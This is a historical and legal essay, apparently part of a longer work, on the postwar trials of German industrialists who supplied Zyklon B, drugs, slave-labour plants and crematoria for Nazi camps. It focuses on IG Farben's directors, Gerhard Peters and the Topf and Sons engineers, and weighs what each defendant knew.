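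Either finding would have been enough for an acquittal. If the directors had no influence over Degesch, they were in the same position as Drosihn, Tesch's technician, who could not be guilty whatever he knew, because he had no say over the deliveries. But the finding that they had no influence is the more doubtful of the two. Although five seats out of eleven are not a majority, the chairman of a board can normally expect the manager to answer his questions. The judges mentioned no occasion on which Mann had tried to influence Peters and failed.

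Acquitting directors because they met rarely and read reports with little detail is also uncomfortable, since directors can arrange both. However, the judges cited no evidence that these men had suspected anything, so their conduct falls short of wilful blindness.

They might not have learned much from better reports anyway. The East German law journal Neue Justiz (1966) gives Zyklon B production as about 180 tonnes in 1939 and 411 tonnes in 1943. By Evonik's estimate, the murders would account for only about four of the 411 tonnes.

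The judges reached a similar conclusion without those figures. They held that knowing about the volume of production or about large shipments to concentration camps would not alone show that someone knew about the killing, because crowded camps without proper sanitation were well known to need insecticide. The word "alone" leaves room for large shipments to support other evidence, as they did against Tesch.

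Peters was the only person inside Degesch whose evidence the judges discussed on this point, and his testimony helped the defence. He testified that in the summer of 1943 he met Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer introduced to him by the director of the Waffen-SS health institute. Gerstein swore him to secrecy on pain of death and told him about the extermination programme. The two then discussed at length different ways to kill people, including with Zyklon B. Peters said he had been extremely careful to keep the secret, and he denied that any of the defendants had known.

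The judges called Peters's testimony "highly important", but one part is more credible than the other. He had strong reason to hide the meeting with Gerstein, so his admission that it took place is probably true. He risked nothing by giving his assurance about the directors. He could testify to what he had told them, but not to what they might have heard from somebody else or what anyone knew before the summer of 1943. Still, the prosecution had to prove that the directors knew, and doubts about Peters's testimony did not prove it.

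### The same argument in two courtrooms

The judges in Nuremberg rejected much the same reasoning that had helped to convict Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy. The men's jobs explain some of the difference. Weinbacher confirmed orders himself, so he at least knew that gas was going to Auschwitz, and the Hamburg court could infer from this that he knew about the killing. The prosecution in Nuremberg had not shown that Mann, Hörlein and Wurster even knew about the shipments.

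The testimony also differed. Three of Tesch's former employees linked him to talk or papers about killing people, and the officers trying him could infer from his knowledge that his deputy knew too. At Nuremberg, the manager of Degesch said he had kept the secret from everyone above him.

United States Military Tribunal VI also applied a stricter rule than the Judge Advocate in Hamburg, who had relied on what a man like Tesch must have known. In dealing with the charge about drugs, the tribunal held that if credible evidence supports two reasonable inferences, one of guilt and one of innocence, the court must choose innocence. Under that rule Weinbacher would have had a good chance of acquittal, since typhus was a reasonable explanation for the orders. Tesch's chance would have been much worse unless the judges disbelieved his stenographer.

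### Drugs for the SS doctors

Typhus was also central to the charge that Hörlein, Mann and Carl Lautenschläger had supplied drugs and vaccines for criminal experiments. The judges were convinced that SS doctors had deliberately infected healthy prisoners with typhus and then treated them with IG Farben's drugs, and that many had died.

In this case the company had a strong commercial motive. The accepted typhus vaccine was made from the intestines of infected lice, and a skilled scientist could make only enough for ten people in a day. One of IG Farben's divisions had developed a method using chicken eggs that let a technician make enough for 15,000. But the medical profession had not accepted the new vaccine, and the company was "extremely anxious" for somebody to test it.

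The prosecution had no direct proof that the three men knew how the SS was carrying out the tests, so it relied on circumstantial evidence. SS doctors had carried out criminal experiments specifically to test IG Farben's products, and the company had chosen some of these doctors to test its drugs. The prosecution argued that their reports to the company should have made the crimes obvious, and that the company had sent suspiciously large quantities of drugs directly to the camps.

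The judges saw nothing suspicious in the quantities, because a camp with typhus had a legitimate need for vaccine. The dispute over the doctors' reports was about how to translate the German word *Versuch*. The prosecution translated it as "experiment", and the defence as "test", meaning the ordinary trial of a new drug on people who were already ill. The judges applied their rule about two reasonable inferences and acquitted.

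*Versuch* can mean either, so it is poor evidence for both sides. The doctors' written accounts of their patients would have been far more useful. For example, if a doctor knew the exact day on which each patient caught typhus, that would suggest the patients had been infected deliberately. The judges expressly declined to go into detail, so it is difficult to tell how closely they had examined these accounts. Lindner observes that the charge of human experimentation played a smaller part in the trial than one would expect from such monstrous crimes.

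A better point for the defence was that IG Farben stopped sending drugs to these doctors as soon as it suspected them of misconduct. The judges gave no date for this, and prisoners may have died before then. But if a supplier stops when he becomes suspicious, it is hard to call him a knowing accomplice, at least for what he supplied earlier.

### The plant at Auschwitz

The tribunal did convict five defendants for the use of slave labor at Auschwitz. IG Farben had built a factory near the camp to make fuel and buna, a synthetic rubber. Prisoners from the camp worked on its construction, so these defendants could hardly claim that they had not known about the prisoners.

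The government wanted a new rubber plant and told IG Farben to find a site in Silesia, but the company chose Auschwitz itself. The area had coal, water, nearby raw materials and distance from Allied bombers, as well as a concentration camp. The evidence conflicted on how much the camp had influenced the choice, and the judges concluded that it was an important factor but perhaps not the deciding one. By October 1941, the camp was providing 1,300 men for a site where 2,700 were working.

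In the first winter, many prisoners had too little food and clothing for heavy labour, and the SS sent many who became too weak to work to the gas chambers at Birkenau. In 1942 IG Farben had a separate camp, Monowitz, built across the road from the site. The SS continued to remove prisoners who could not work. Rumours about the selections were common among the labourers, and some worked until they collapsed because they were afraid to go to the camp hospital. The judges credited the company with paying for hot soup at noon and some extra clothing.

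| Defendant | Connection with the plant | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Otto Ambros | Recommended the site and planned the rubber works | 8 years |
| Walter Dürrfeld | Chief engineer, later manager of construction | 8 years |
| Fritz ter Meer | Ambros's superior; chaired the committee that funded Monowitz | 7 years, for plunder as well |
| Heinrich Bütefisch | Planned the fuel works | 6 years |
| Carl Krauch | Distributed labour among chemical plants for the government | 6 years |

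The judges convicted these men over the use of forced labour. They found that the company had used the prisoners knowing that the SS abused them, but they did not treat the defendants as accessories to the gassing of the workers whom the SS had taken away. They did not find that Krauch had known of the abuse, and convicted him because he had knowingly helped to allocate forced labourers.

The case against ter Meer resembles the one against Weinbacher. Ter Meer said he did not recall Ambros telling him, when they discussed the site, that the camp would supply some of the labour, though he admitted that Ambros had probably mentioned it. The judges replied that it would be unreasonable to suppose the two men had discussed transport, water and building materials but not labour, one of the main problems of the project. So the judges were willing to infer what a senior man knew from his position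 and his regular contact with a subordinate.

They had more evidence than the Hamburg court had against Weinbacher. Ter Meer had attended a meeting in October 1941 at which an official praised the camp's "very valuable" support, he had visited the site twice, and his committee had funded Monowitz. Prisoners' labour was also recorded in the minutes of construction meetings, whereas Gerstein had threatened Peters with death if he talked about the gas. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a superior would hear about the labour, but much riskier to assume that he would hear about the gas.

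### Necessity and Judge Hebert's dissent

Most of the other directors also knew about the forced labour. The judges said that all the plant managers on trial knew that IG Farben's plants employed foreign forced workers, prisoners of war and concentration camp prisoners. They acquitted these directors on the defence of *necessity*, which here meant that the state had left them no real choice.

The directors argued that the government had set their production quotas, controlled the supply of labour and threatened anyone who disobeyed with a concentration camp or death. The judges largely believed them. They thought a director who openly refused to use forced labour would have faced swift punishment as a saboteur, and cited credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of such a director.

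An order from the state was not a defence by itself. The International Military Tribunal, which had tried Göring and other Nazi leaders, had said the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible". United States Military Tribunal VI took this to mean that an order which leaves no moral choice is a complete defence. It then looked at how other courts had treated industrialists. Another American tribunal had accepted necessity as a defence for four men in Friedrich Flick's steel company, but had convicted Flick and his colleague Weiss because they had sought to build more railway wagons than their quota required, and Weiss had obtained Russian prisoners of war to do the work. A French court had convicted the steelmaker Hermann Röchling, who had urged the German government to conscript young Belgians and Russians.

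The judges derived from these cases the rule that decided most of the trial. A defendant could not plead necessity if he was responsible for the order, did more than it required, or acted on his own initiative.

The Auschwitz plant was different because nobody had forced IG Farben to build it there or to employ the prisoners. Ter Meer testified that Rudolf Höss, the camp's commandant, had wanted to keep the prisoners working inside the camp. The judges took this as a sign that the company's officials had asked for them. Krauch had also written to the government in January 1944 to praise his staff's initiative in obtaining labour.

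Eight plant managers sat with ter Meer and Ambros on the company's Technical Committee. According to the director of the committee's office, the committee approved money for barracks for 160,000 foreign workers, and its members "certainly knew" that the company employed prisoners and forced labourers. The judges acquitted all eight managers. They were not convinced that any of the eight had shown initiative in obtaining forced labour at his own plant, or had known of the initiative Ambros and others were showing at Auschwitz. They acquitted seven other members of the management board on similar grounds, including its chairman, Hermann Schmitz. A director could therefore know that the company used forced labour and vote to fund the workers' barracks without being guilty, provided he did not know that his colleagues had sought prisoners.

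Judge Hebert disagreed with this part of the decision. He accepted that the Reich was a reign of terror, but he did not believe that terror had made the directors use forced labour. In his view, they needed workers and the government offered them some, so "their will coincided with the governmental solution". He quoted one defendant's explanation that the company had not objected because "we simply did not have enough workers any longer". Hebert would have convicted every member of the management board on this count, fifteen more men than his colleagues did. In his statement in court, he did not object to the findings on gas and drugs.

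The majority and Hebert differed on what compulsion means. A manager who is short of five hundred workers might be delighted when the labour office orders him to take five hundred deported Ukrainians. The majority would ask whether he could safely have refused and whether he did more than the order required. Hebert would ask whether he took them because of the threat behind the order, and would convict him because he would have taken them anyway.

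The majority and Hebert also seem to have disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. The majority acquitted the plant managers because the evidence did not convince it that they had shown initiative. Hebert wrote that the defendants "have not established the defense of necessity". Because there was so little evidence about individual motives, this difference alone could decide a case.

Hebert's account fits the necessity defence better, because the defence is meant to excuse people who acted because of a threat, and these men would have acted without one. The majority's approach is easier to apply, since a court can find letters asking for prisoners but can only guess what a man would have done in a free country. But the line between initiative and obedience is not very clear, because a company could get workers only by telling the labour office that it needed them. The tribunal in Flick's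 case did not count this against the men it acquitted.

Few people were satisfied with the result. Lindner records that the defendants complained of victors' justice, while Telford Taylor, the chief American prosecutor, thought the evidence was the strongest in any of the trials of industrialists but felt that it had made little impression on two of the judges. Josiah DuBois, who led the prosecution, wrote that the sentences were "light enough to please a chicken thief". Taylor and DuBois were hardly neutral, but most later writers have agreed with DuBois. The criticism is persuasive on forced labour, where a member of the court shared much of it, but less persuasive on the gas, because no witness told the judges that Mann, Hörlein or Wurster knew about the killing.

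### The man who admitted knowing

Peters's account of his meeting with Gerstein had helped the directors, but it also proved that he had known about the killing since the summer of 1943. Degesch continued to supply the gas after that, and German prosecutors charged Peters as an accessory to murder.

The prosecutors' charge covered only deaths from gas that Peters sent to Auschwitz after Gerstein's disclosure, so it was more careful about timing than the British charge against Tesch. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Juror Faints When Mass Poisoning of Jews Is Described*, they limited the case to 300,000 deaths because they believed that the SS had killed at least that many people with this gas.

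In the first judgment, in March 1949, the court sentenced Peters to five years in prison and acquitted two other Degesch employees, Hans Ulrich Kaufmann and Karl Amend, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. The British had hanged Tesch, whose conduct was much the same if his stenographer told the truth.

The case then moved between German courts for six years. Peters received sentences of between four and a half and five years in the earlier rounds, and six years in a later one, in which the prosecution had sought sixteen. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Chemist Sentenced for Supplying Gas to Nazi Gas Chambers* attributes the repeated retrials to the leniency of the sentences and counts seven trials in all. The Frankfurt court acquitted Peters in the last verdict on 27 May 1955, a date recorded in Archivportal-D's *Nürnberger Prozesse, KV-Anklage, Interrogations*. In *Kurt Gerstein's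 Actions and Intentions in Light of Three Post-War Legal Proceedings* (1999), the historian Valerie Hébert, who worked from the court files, counts that verdict as the seventh revision of the 1949 judgment.

According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted* (1955), the court still found that Peters had supplied at least 5,000 pounds of the gas in full knowledge that the SS would use it to asphyxiate people. It acquitted him because a 1953 change to the penal code meant that aiding a failed attempt to kill was no longer a crime.

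The SS murdered people at Auschwitz, but it might never have killed anyone with the gas Peters sent. In that case, he had tried to assist in murder without assisting in it. A court could have punished him for that before the law changed, but by 1955 it could not, so the prosecution needed to prove that his gas had killed someone.

### Could anyone trace the gas?

The prosecutor, Halama, asked the court to acquit Peters. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Prosecutor Asks Acquittal of Nazi Who Supplied Gas to Kill Jews* quotes him as citing a "lack of unassailable proof" that the SS had used Peters's shipments on its victims. Former SS men and survivors had seen Zyklon B in the camp, but the agency's *German Court Hears Testimony on Gassing of Jews in Camps* reports that none of them had seen Peters's product used in the gas chambers. Both the defence and the judge emphasised this.

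Halama also accepted the defence's suggestion that Gerstein, who was responsible for obtaining the gas, might have destroyed it or used it as a disinfectant. Gerstein's history made this somewhat plausible. Hébert describes him as a devout Protestant and mining engineer whom the Gestapo arrested in 1936 for sending banned religious pamphlets to senior justice officials. He joined the Waffen-SS in 1941 intending to work against the regime from the inside. But after his arrest he had also tried to get back into the Nazi Party, assuring it of his renewed loyalty. He died in July 1945, so no court trying Peters could ask him what he had done with the gas.

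The doubt about tracing is weaker if Gerstein's part is left out. Gas from different deliveries is interchangeable, and nobody in the camp had a reason to record which tin had come from whom. Van Pelt calculated that the SS used 2 to 4 percent of Tesch's 1943 deliveries for killing. If the same share applied to Peters's 5,000 pounds, between 100 and 200 pounds went into the gas chambers. Although any particular tin was probably not used for killing, some almost certainly were, and a court could have convicted Peters without identifying which ones.

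The best argument for Peters was that Gerstein, who had asked him for the poison, was too decent to use it for killing. The acquittal depends on Gerstein having kept the whole supply away from the killing, because even half of it would have been enough. It is reasonable to doubt that an officer could do this for months without anyone noticing, but the prosecution had to exclude the possibility, and its best witness was dead.

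The prosecution might have avoided this problem by focusing on the gas that Tesch's firm was selling to Auschwitz. Degesch also marketed that gas, and Gerstein had no obvious way to intercept the deliveries. If the prosecution could show that Peters knew where the gas was going and could have stopped it, the case would not have depended on Gerstein's conscience. It is unclear why this did not decide the case.

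Peters's defence would not have helped Tesch much, because nobody suggested that a secret opponent of the regime had been disposing of Tesch's gas. The Judge Advocate in Hamburg did not require the prosecution to trace the gas. The Frankfurt court in effect added to his list the requirement that the gas Peters supplied must have contributed to a killing.

Olsen, the hypothetical wholesaler, illustrates the effect of that requirement. Suppose the commander tells her he will gas his prisoners, and she sends him a hundred tins, but he leaves them in a shed and uses a competitor's. Olsen has not helped to kill anyone, though she is no better a person than the competitor and could not have known that her tins would go unused. She can be punished only if the law covers failed attempts to help, and German law had stopped covering them two years before Peters's last trial.

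These reasons come from journalists, who made some mistakes. They called the product potassium cyanide, although it was hydrogen cyanide, and credited Peters with inventing it, although the Nuremberg judges named Walter Heerdt as the inventor. But their accounts of the verdict and the prosecutor's speech agree on the legal ground, and that ground makes sense of an otherwise baffling result.

According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Jews Protest Acquittal of Producer of Extermination Gas*, the Central Council of Jews in Germany called for an appeal and objected that the prosecution had never asked Jewish organisations to help find witnesses to the use of Zyklon B at Auschwitz. Such witnesses could have described the gassings, but they would have had great difficulty telling Peters's deliveries from anyone else's. Peters returned to a management job at a chemical plant near Cologne.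 He too appealed, seeking his legal costs and compensation for his time in custody, as the agency's *Nazi Producer of Gas for Death Camps Seeks Compensation* (1955) reported.

Neue Justiz, which was hostile to West Germany and its industrialists, reported in 1966 that Peters, appearing as a witness in another case, claimed to have assumed that the SS wanted Zyklon B without its warning agent for "humane" executions. The warning agent alerted people to the gas, so an order without it should have worried a pesticide expert far more than a large order would. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with his earlier testimony at Nuremberg that Gerstein had told him about a programme of extermination.

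## Designing for the purpose: the crematorium engineers of Topf and Sons

Tesch and Peters sold a standard product, so the cases against them depended mostly on what others had told them. Topf and Sons built its crematorium equipment to order, and an engineer needs to know what a machine will do to make it work. Each time the SS wanted something new, Topf's engineers learned more about what was happening in the camps.

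Soviet counterintelligence officers arrested four of the firm's senior men in March 1946. Kurt Prüfer designed all the ovens that Topf installed in concentration camps and handled the firm's dealings with the SS. Karl Schultze headed the ventilation department. Fritz Sander, an engineer in his mid-sixties, invented an oven in 1942 that would have burned bodies continuously, but nobody built it. Gustav Braun managed production.

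### From the funeral home to the camps

German regulations of 1934 required crematoria to burn one body at a time and keep each person's ashes separate. Topf followed these rules when it supplied funeral homes. According to the writer Karen Bartlett, Prüfer and Ludwig Topf, one of the two brothers who ran the firm, saw themselves as leaders of a movement to bring dignity to death.

They gave this up quickly when the SS became a customer. In 1939, after an outbreak of disease killed many prisoners at Buchenwald, Topf supplied the camp with mobile ovens. Prüfer designed one with two *muffles*, the chambers that hold the bodies, which already broke the regulations, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Bartlett notes that Prüfer carefully wrote "incineration chamber" on his design instead of "cremation chamber". Later ovens had a rounded opening instead of the usual coffin-sized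 square one, so that the SS could push in several bodies at once.

Topf also sold ash containers and fireclay plaques for identifying the dead. Until about 1942, German families could pay for the ashes of a relative who had died at Buchenwald, and the SS sent them a container filled at random. According to the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance, the memorial at the old factory, nobody could have separated the ashes in these ovens. Prüfer, who designed the ovens, was in a good position to know that the labels were false.

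None of this proves that Prüfer knew about murder. A camp with an epidemic might need to burn bodies quickly, and he could have been indifferent to the dignity of dead prisoners without thinking that anyone had killed them. He told a Soviet interrogator in 1948 that SS building officials had always given him epidemics as the reason, which was a plausible explanation for the ovens of 1939.

It became less convincing as the orders grew. In autumn 1941 the SS was planning Birkenau as a huge camp for Soviet prisoners of war, and Prüfer designed a three-muffle oven for its crematorium. While Birkenau was still under construction, the SS made it the centre of the murder of Europe's Jews. The SS may not yet have intended the oven for the victims of gas chambers when Prüfer first drew it, so what he and his colleagues did after the camp's purpose changed is more important evidence.

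### Fitting out the gas chambers

By early 1943 Prüfer was working so closely with the SS that he was hardly an outside supplier. Pressac's *Auschwitz: Technique and Operation of the Gas Chambers* (1989) reports that the SS construction office made him technical adviser for all four of the new crematoria at Birkenau. When the office came under pressure in January 1943 because two of the buildings were late, Prüfer wrote a progress report on SS letterhead defending the pace of the work.

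The faster the SS could burn bodies, the more people it could kill. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes the disposal of bodies as the main obstacle that slowed the killing at Auschwitz. Someone who built only ovens would therefore have a poor defence if he claimed that his help came after the murders. That defence would not cover Topf's ventilation work at all, because it was for the gas chambers themselves.

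Ventilation is ambiguous on its own, because a mortuary also needs fresh air, and "morgue" was the SS's cover name for the basement gas chambers. But Prüfer also proposed heating the gas chamber with waste heat from the ovens. A mortuary should be cold, whereas Zyklon B works best in a warm room, at about 26 degrees Celsius according to the memorial. Prüfer also hoped this would cool the ovens' draught equipment. The SS adopted his idea at once, but the equipment continued to overheat and the SS eventually had to remove it.

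The firm's own papers also contain terms that do not fit a mortuary. A note of a telephone conversation refers to a "gas cellar", and the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance identifies handwritten marks on it from Ludwig Topf, Braun and two other managers. In March 1943 the fitter Heinrich Messing worked thirty-five hours of overtime in one week to install ventilation in the two basement rooms of Crematorium II. In his report he called the larger one the "undressing room", which would not have been needed if the basement were only for corpses.

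The gas cellar was in the basement of a crematorium, where a room for delousing the clothes of living people would make very little sense. The camps did have delousing rooms, and people undressed before using them, but Prüfer and Schultze had no need to guess what this room was for, because they went to Birkenau and saw it. It is slightly more plausible that a manager in Erfurt who saw only the telephone note took it for a delousing room.

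Adapting a design can prove knowledge. If the commander in the earlier example orders ordinary fumigant from Olsen, she can tell herself that he needs it to kill lice. But he might then ask her to design a system that will clear the gas from a sealed cellar, and later ask how to warm the cellar before the gas goes in. To do that job properly, she has to ask what will be in the room, and each request rules out more innocent explanations until none are left.

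Pressac went further and called Topf the only civilian firm "directly and wittingly involved" in the extermination of the Jews at Auschwitz. He contrasted it with Degesch, whose product also had an innocent use. The contrast with Degesch is fair, but "only" is too strong. If Tesch's stenographer told the truth, Tesch and Stabenow knowingly supplied gas for the same chambers.

### What each man knew, and when

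The date when Prüfer learned of the killings matters because most of Topf's work for Birkenau was over by mid-1943. In an interrogation on 5 March 1946, which The Holocaust History Project reproduces from the historian Gerald Fleming's extracts, he said he had known since spring 1943 that the SS was killing innocent people in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. He claimed to have visited the camp five times, beginning early that year. This account was convenient for him because it meant he had designed the ovens and seen most of them built before he found out.

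The memorial, Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne, rejects this. A note to one of Prüfer's interrogations in its *Preservation of Evidence* states that he learned of the gassings as early as spring 1942, and the memorial counts at least a dozen visits to Birkenau rather than five. The earlier date is more plausible, and Prüfer's account of his visits was certainly incomplete. He described watching men at Auschwitz push two or three bodies at a time into ovens that still could not keep up. *Carlo Mattogno and interrogations of Topf engineers* (2006), a rebuttal of a Holocaust denier published by Holocaust Controversies, points out that this must have been at the old crematorium in the main camp, before the ones at Birkenau existed.

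Even by Prüfer's own account of when he learned of the killings, he kept working for the SS afterward. He returned in autumn 1943 to look at a faulty chimney, in early 1944 to inspect the repair, and in September or October 1944 to discuss moving the crematoria away from the advancing front. According to Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne's *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS*, the firm was still helping the SS in February 1945, after Soviet troops had reached Auschwitz, with a plan to rebuild the Birkenau extermination facilities in Austria.

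Schultze had less room for doubt than Prüfer, because he worked only on the ventilation. The memorial holds that the engineers understood the purpose of these systems while still planning them. Schultze often went to Birkenau with Prüfer. Prüfer said Schultze was there in spring 1943, on a visit when Prüfer saw about sixty bodies of men and women awaiting cremation, watched six of them burn, and concluded that the ovens were working well.

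The best evidence about Sander is a letter he wrote to the Topf brothers on 14 September 1942. He thought the existing ovens were too slow for a place like Auschwitz, even when the SS filled each muffle with several bodies. He proposed a four-storey oven modelled on a large refuse incinerator. Bodies would enter on a kind of conveyor belt and slide down a zigzag of sloping grates, catching fire from the bodies below. After two days of preheating, the oven would need no fuel other than the bodies. Sander wanted a patent quickly because he expected competitors to have similar ideas.

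Sander wrote that he was quite aware that such an oven was "purely [...] a facility for extermination". The phrase could be a confession of murder, but he may have meant only the destruction of bodies, since he went on to say that users would have to give up reverence, separate ashes and feelings of any kind. Either way, the letter proves that he expected an enormous and continuing supply of bodies. When a Soviet interrogator later told him that he had known about the mass killing when he designed the oven, Sander did not deny it. He answered that he had seen it as his duty to help Germany win the war, just as an aircraft engineer would.

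The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes the patent application, dated 26 October 1942, to Prüfer instead. Sander is more likely to have been the inventor, given his letter and his statement that he had submitted the design in Berlin himself. Prüfer had a rival proposal for a high-performance oven.

The case against Braun is the weakest. He did not design anything for the gas chambers, and the main wartime evidence of his knowledge is his initials on the telephone note. A manager may initial a note after reading only the first line. But the work passed through his workshops, and the note was about a "gas cellar" in a crematorium, so a court would have had more evidence than his position in the firm, and more than it took to hang Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy.

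A person's position at Topf would have been poor evidence of knowledge on its own, because many people there knew nothing of the killing. In 1985 Pressac traced two French draughtsmen who had come to the firm in 1943 under a compulsory labour scheme and had worked on grain silos. One did not know that Topf made cremation ovens, and neither had heard of any connection with Auschwitz.

### Pay, rivalry and the risk of refusing

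Prüfer's letters to his employers are mostly about money and recognition. In February 1941 he resigned after twenty-one years with the firm, complaining that his salary had fallen from 630 Reichsmark to 360 and that the Topf brothers had broken their promises. They persuaded him to stay with a raise of 24 Reichsmark, according to the journalist Pierre Hazan in *When business helped a genocide*. He later received a single bonus for his camp ovens after requesting it in writing. Liberation Route quotes him telling his superiors that the ovens performed a third better than he had planned and asking for the promised payment as soon as possible. The firm supplied ovens of the same type to Birkenau.

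A court could use the request for a bonus as evidence that he followed the ovens' performance closely and was proud of it, though the request does not show that he wanted anyone dead.

The firm as a whole did not need the work. Rüdiger Bender, a historian who chairs the memorial's support group, told Hazan that camp orders made up only 2 percent of turnover and that the SS paid badly. The Topf brothers had both joined the Nazi party in 1933, but they were not enthusiastic Nazis. TIME reports that they protected several half-Jewish employees, including Willy Wiemokli, who saw the plans for the crematoria and later learned that the Nazis had murdered his father at Auschwitz. Bender guesses that Prüfer and Sander, who disliked each other, were competing to prove who was the better engineer. In *The Ovenbuilders of the Holocaust*, Van Baar and Huisman (2012) similarly find that the case fits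 familiar explanations of corporate crime, such as rivalry between parts of a firm and the gradual normalising of bad conduct. They add that the Nazi regime strongly affected both the opportunity for the crime and the lack of control.

Prüfer gave his interrogators a different explanation. According to Facing History & Ourselves' *The Technology of Mass Murder*, he said that he had a contract, that his work was important to the state, and that the Gestapo would have "liquidated" him if he had refused to go on.

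He may have believed it, but little evidence supports it. Facing History & Ourselves notes that scholars have found no evidence of any German executed for refusing to take part in the murder of Jews. Alexandra Hudson of Reuters reports archive evidence in *Auschwitz oven builders scrutinized at exhibition* that the Topf brothers faced no personal risk if they declined SS orders. The historian Annegret Schüle told DW that nobody forced the company to build the ovens, and that it worked hard to beat competitors such as Heinrich Kori of Berlin. Kori also wanted the contracts, so the SS had another potential supplier.

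Prüfer's resignation letter shows that in early 1941 he thought he could simply leave. The brothers could have let him go and ended their business with the SS without much difficulty, because that business depended on him. The letter predates the gassings, so it does not prove that he could have left safely in 1943, when he knew a dangerous secret. But the firm also argued with the SS about guarantee terms as one business with another, which frightened people do not usually do.

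Refusing would probably have meant losing a bonus or, for a younger man, his exemption from military service. Messing, a fitter carrying out instructions, had the best reason to be afraid, since the Nazis had already imprisoned him once as a Communist. The suggestion to heat the gas chamber and the design for the four-storey oven came from Prüfer and Sander themselves. Nobody had ordered either one, so fear of refusing an order cannot explain them.

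### Two arrests

Topf fixed a nameplate to each of its ovens. After American troops reached Buchenwald in April 1945, their investigators used the plates to trace the firm to Erfurt. Ludwig Topf had foreseen trouble, and on 27 April he met the works council to agree on what everyone would say. They would claim that the business with the SS had been perfectly normal, and that the firm had supplied only standard ovens, obeyed orders and helped to prevent epidemics. The firm's own drawings contradicted the crucial claim that the ovens were standard.

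The Americans arrested Prüfer on 30 May and released him two weeks later. Pressac suggests that he persuaded them to let him go by presenting the ovens as a health measure, and claims that he came away with an order for a new one for the town. His captors apparently knew only about Buchenwald. The Soviet commission that investigated Auschwitz had already finished its report in early May and placed Prüfer high on a list of fifty people who deserved severe punishment. All the others were high-ranking SS men, according to Hazan.

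Pressac writes that Prüfer returned to his office and destroyed the Auschwitz contracts and correspondence. If he did, he left behind some incriminating papers, which historians later found in the firm's archive. The firm seems to have had little sense of danger. In November 1945 it included Sander's oven for mass use in a list of its patents it gave the local administration so that officials could value its assets.

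Erfurt was by then in the Soviet zone. On 4 March 1946 officers of SMERSH, the Soviet military counterintelligence service, arrested Prüfer, Schultze, Sander and Braun. Some later accounts wrongly date the arrests to 1948. In a company memo of April 1946, which Pressac reproduces, a manager noted that Prüfer had been in prison since 4 March and asked how much of his April salary the firm should pay.

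Sander died of a heart condition within weeks. The other three remained in custody for two years, and in 1948 each received twenty-five years in a penal colony, the heaviest sentence available because the Soviet Union had abolished the death penalty in 1947. They might well have been hanged if they had come before a British court in 1946, as Tesch did. According to Erinnerungsort Topf & Söhne, Prüfer was charged with aiding and abetting "crimes against the civilian population and captive members of the Red Army". The second part of the charge fits Birkenau's first purpose as a camp for Soviet prisoners of war.

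It is less clear who sentenced them. Hazan writes of a trial in Moscow in February 1948 but does not name a court, and interrogators there were still questioning Prüfer on 11 February. Neither he nor the memorial mentions a public hearing, a defence lawyer or a reasoned judgment. The affair was so secret that Pressac, writing in 1989, thought the Soviets had probably executed all four. One of the Soviet administrative boards probably sentenced the men based on their files.

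Prüfer died of a stroke in October 1952, according to Soviet sources. The authorities released Schultze and Braun in 1955 under an amnesty and sent them to East Germany. In 1992 Russian prosecutors refused to rehabilitate the three men, Holocaust Controversies reports, and so let their sentences stand. The refusal carries some weight because Russia was then clearing the names of many people whom the Soviet state had punished unjustly, though prosecutors made the decision without a new trial.

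### How far to trust the interrogations

Western scholars could not see the interrogation records until the Soviet Union collapsed. The Holocaust Chronicle dates Fleming's discovery of the file to May 1993. The file needs careful reading because the men were held in isolation by a security service, and Soviet justice could be arbitrary even when the crimes were real. The historian Leide treats the case of another Auschwitz suspect, Ernst Thiele, as an example of that arbitrariness.

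But these records do not read like confessions that an interrogator dictated, because Prüfer kept trying to reduce his part in the crimes. He moved the date he learned of them to 1943 and insisted that Topf had not built gas chambers but had only installed two ventilation systems in them. Someone inventing a confession would have had little reason to include that distinction.

According to Holocaust Controversies, both Prüfer and Sander said that the Birkenau ovens could burn one body per muffle per hour. The SS construction office had assumed two every half hour, four times that rate. The official Soviet death toll depended on a high capacity, so interrogators who wanted the engineers to support it would have made them give a much higher figure. The engineers' estimate may well have been too low, since they had their own reasons to understate the ovens' capacity.

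Sander and Prüfer also agreed that the SS had put two or three bodies in a muffle at once. Sander had already mentioned muffles stuffed with several bodies in his letter of September 1942, three and a half years before his arrest, when no interrogator could have coerced him. The two prisoners' agreement is weak support by itself if the same officers questioned both and could repeat one man's answers to the other.

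The records are also in Russian, and English readers have mostly depended on Fleming's short extracts. In one of them, Prüfer appears to say that the ovens "could not stand the strain" of two bodies in a muffle, which Holocaust deniers have used to argue that the SS could not have burned so many. Holocaust Controversies retranslated the passage from a copy of the Russian page. In the fuller version, Prüfer was describing the number of bodies at Auschwitz, not a fault in the ovens. He said there were so many dead that the ovens could not keep up even with two or three bodies in each opening.

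The safest course is to use the interrogations only where wartime papers support them. Many such papers survive. For his work on Auschwitz, van Pelt drew on letters, blueprints, minutes of meetings, contractors' bids and invoices in archives in Poland, Russia and Germany. Prüfer's proposal to heat the gas chamber supports his admission that he knew about the gassings, but the papers do not support the date he gave for learning of them. They do support Sander's account of his oven. Prüfer's statement that Schultze designed and installed the ventilation was convenient for Prüfer, but it fits Schultze's position as head of the ventilation department. The wartime papers add least to the evidence against Braun, yet he received the same sentence as the others, and the court gave no reasons.

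### The brothers who owned the firm

Ludwig Topf decided to kill himself on the evening of Prüfer's first arrest and took poison the next morning, 31 May 1945. In his farewell letter he wrote that he had always been decent, "the opposite of a Nazi", and that he and his brother were innocent regarding the crematoria. He also disinherited his brother in it.

Pressac oversimplifies in calling Ludwig Topf's suicide a posthumous admission of the firm's guilt. The letter is full of bitterness about his family, and an innocent man might also fear arrest by a foreign army. The mark Topf left on the note about the gas cellar is much better evidence, and it makes his claim of innocence hard to accept, whatever his reasons for suicide.

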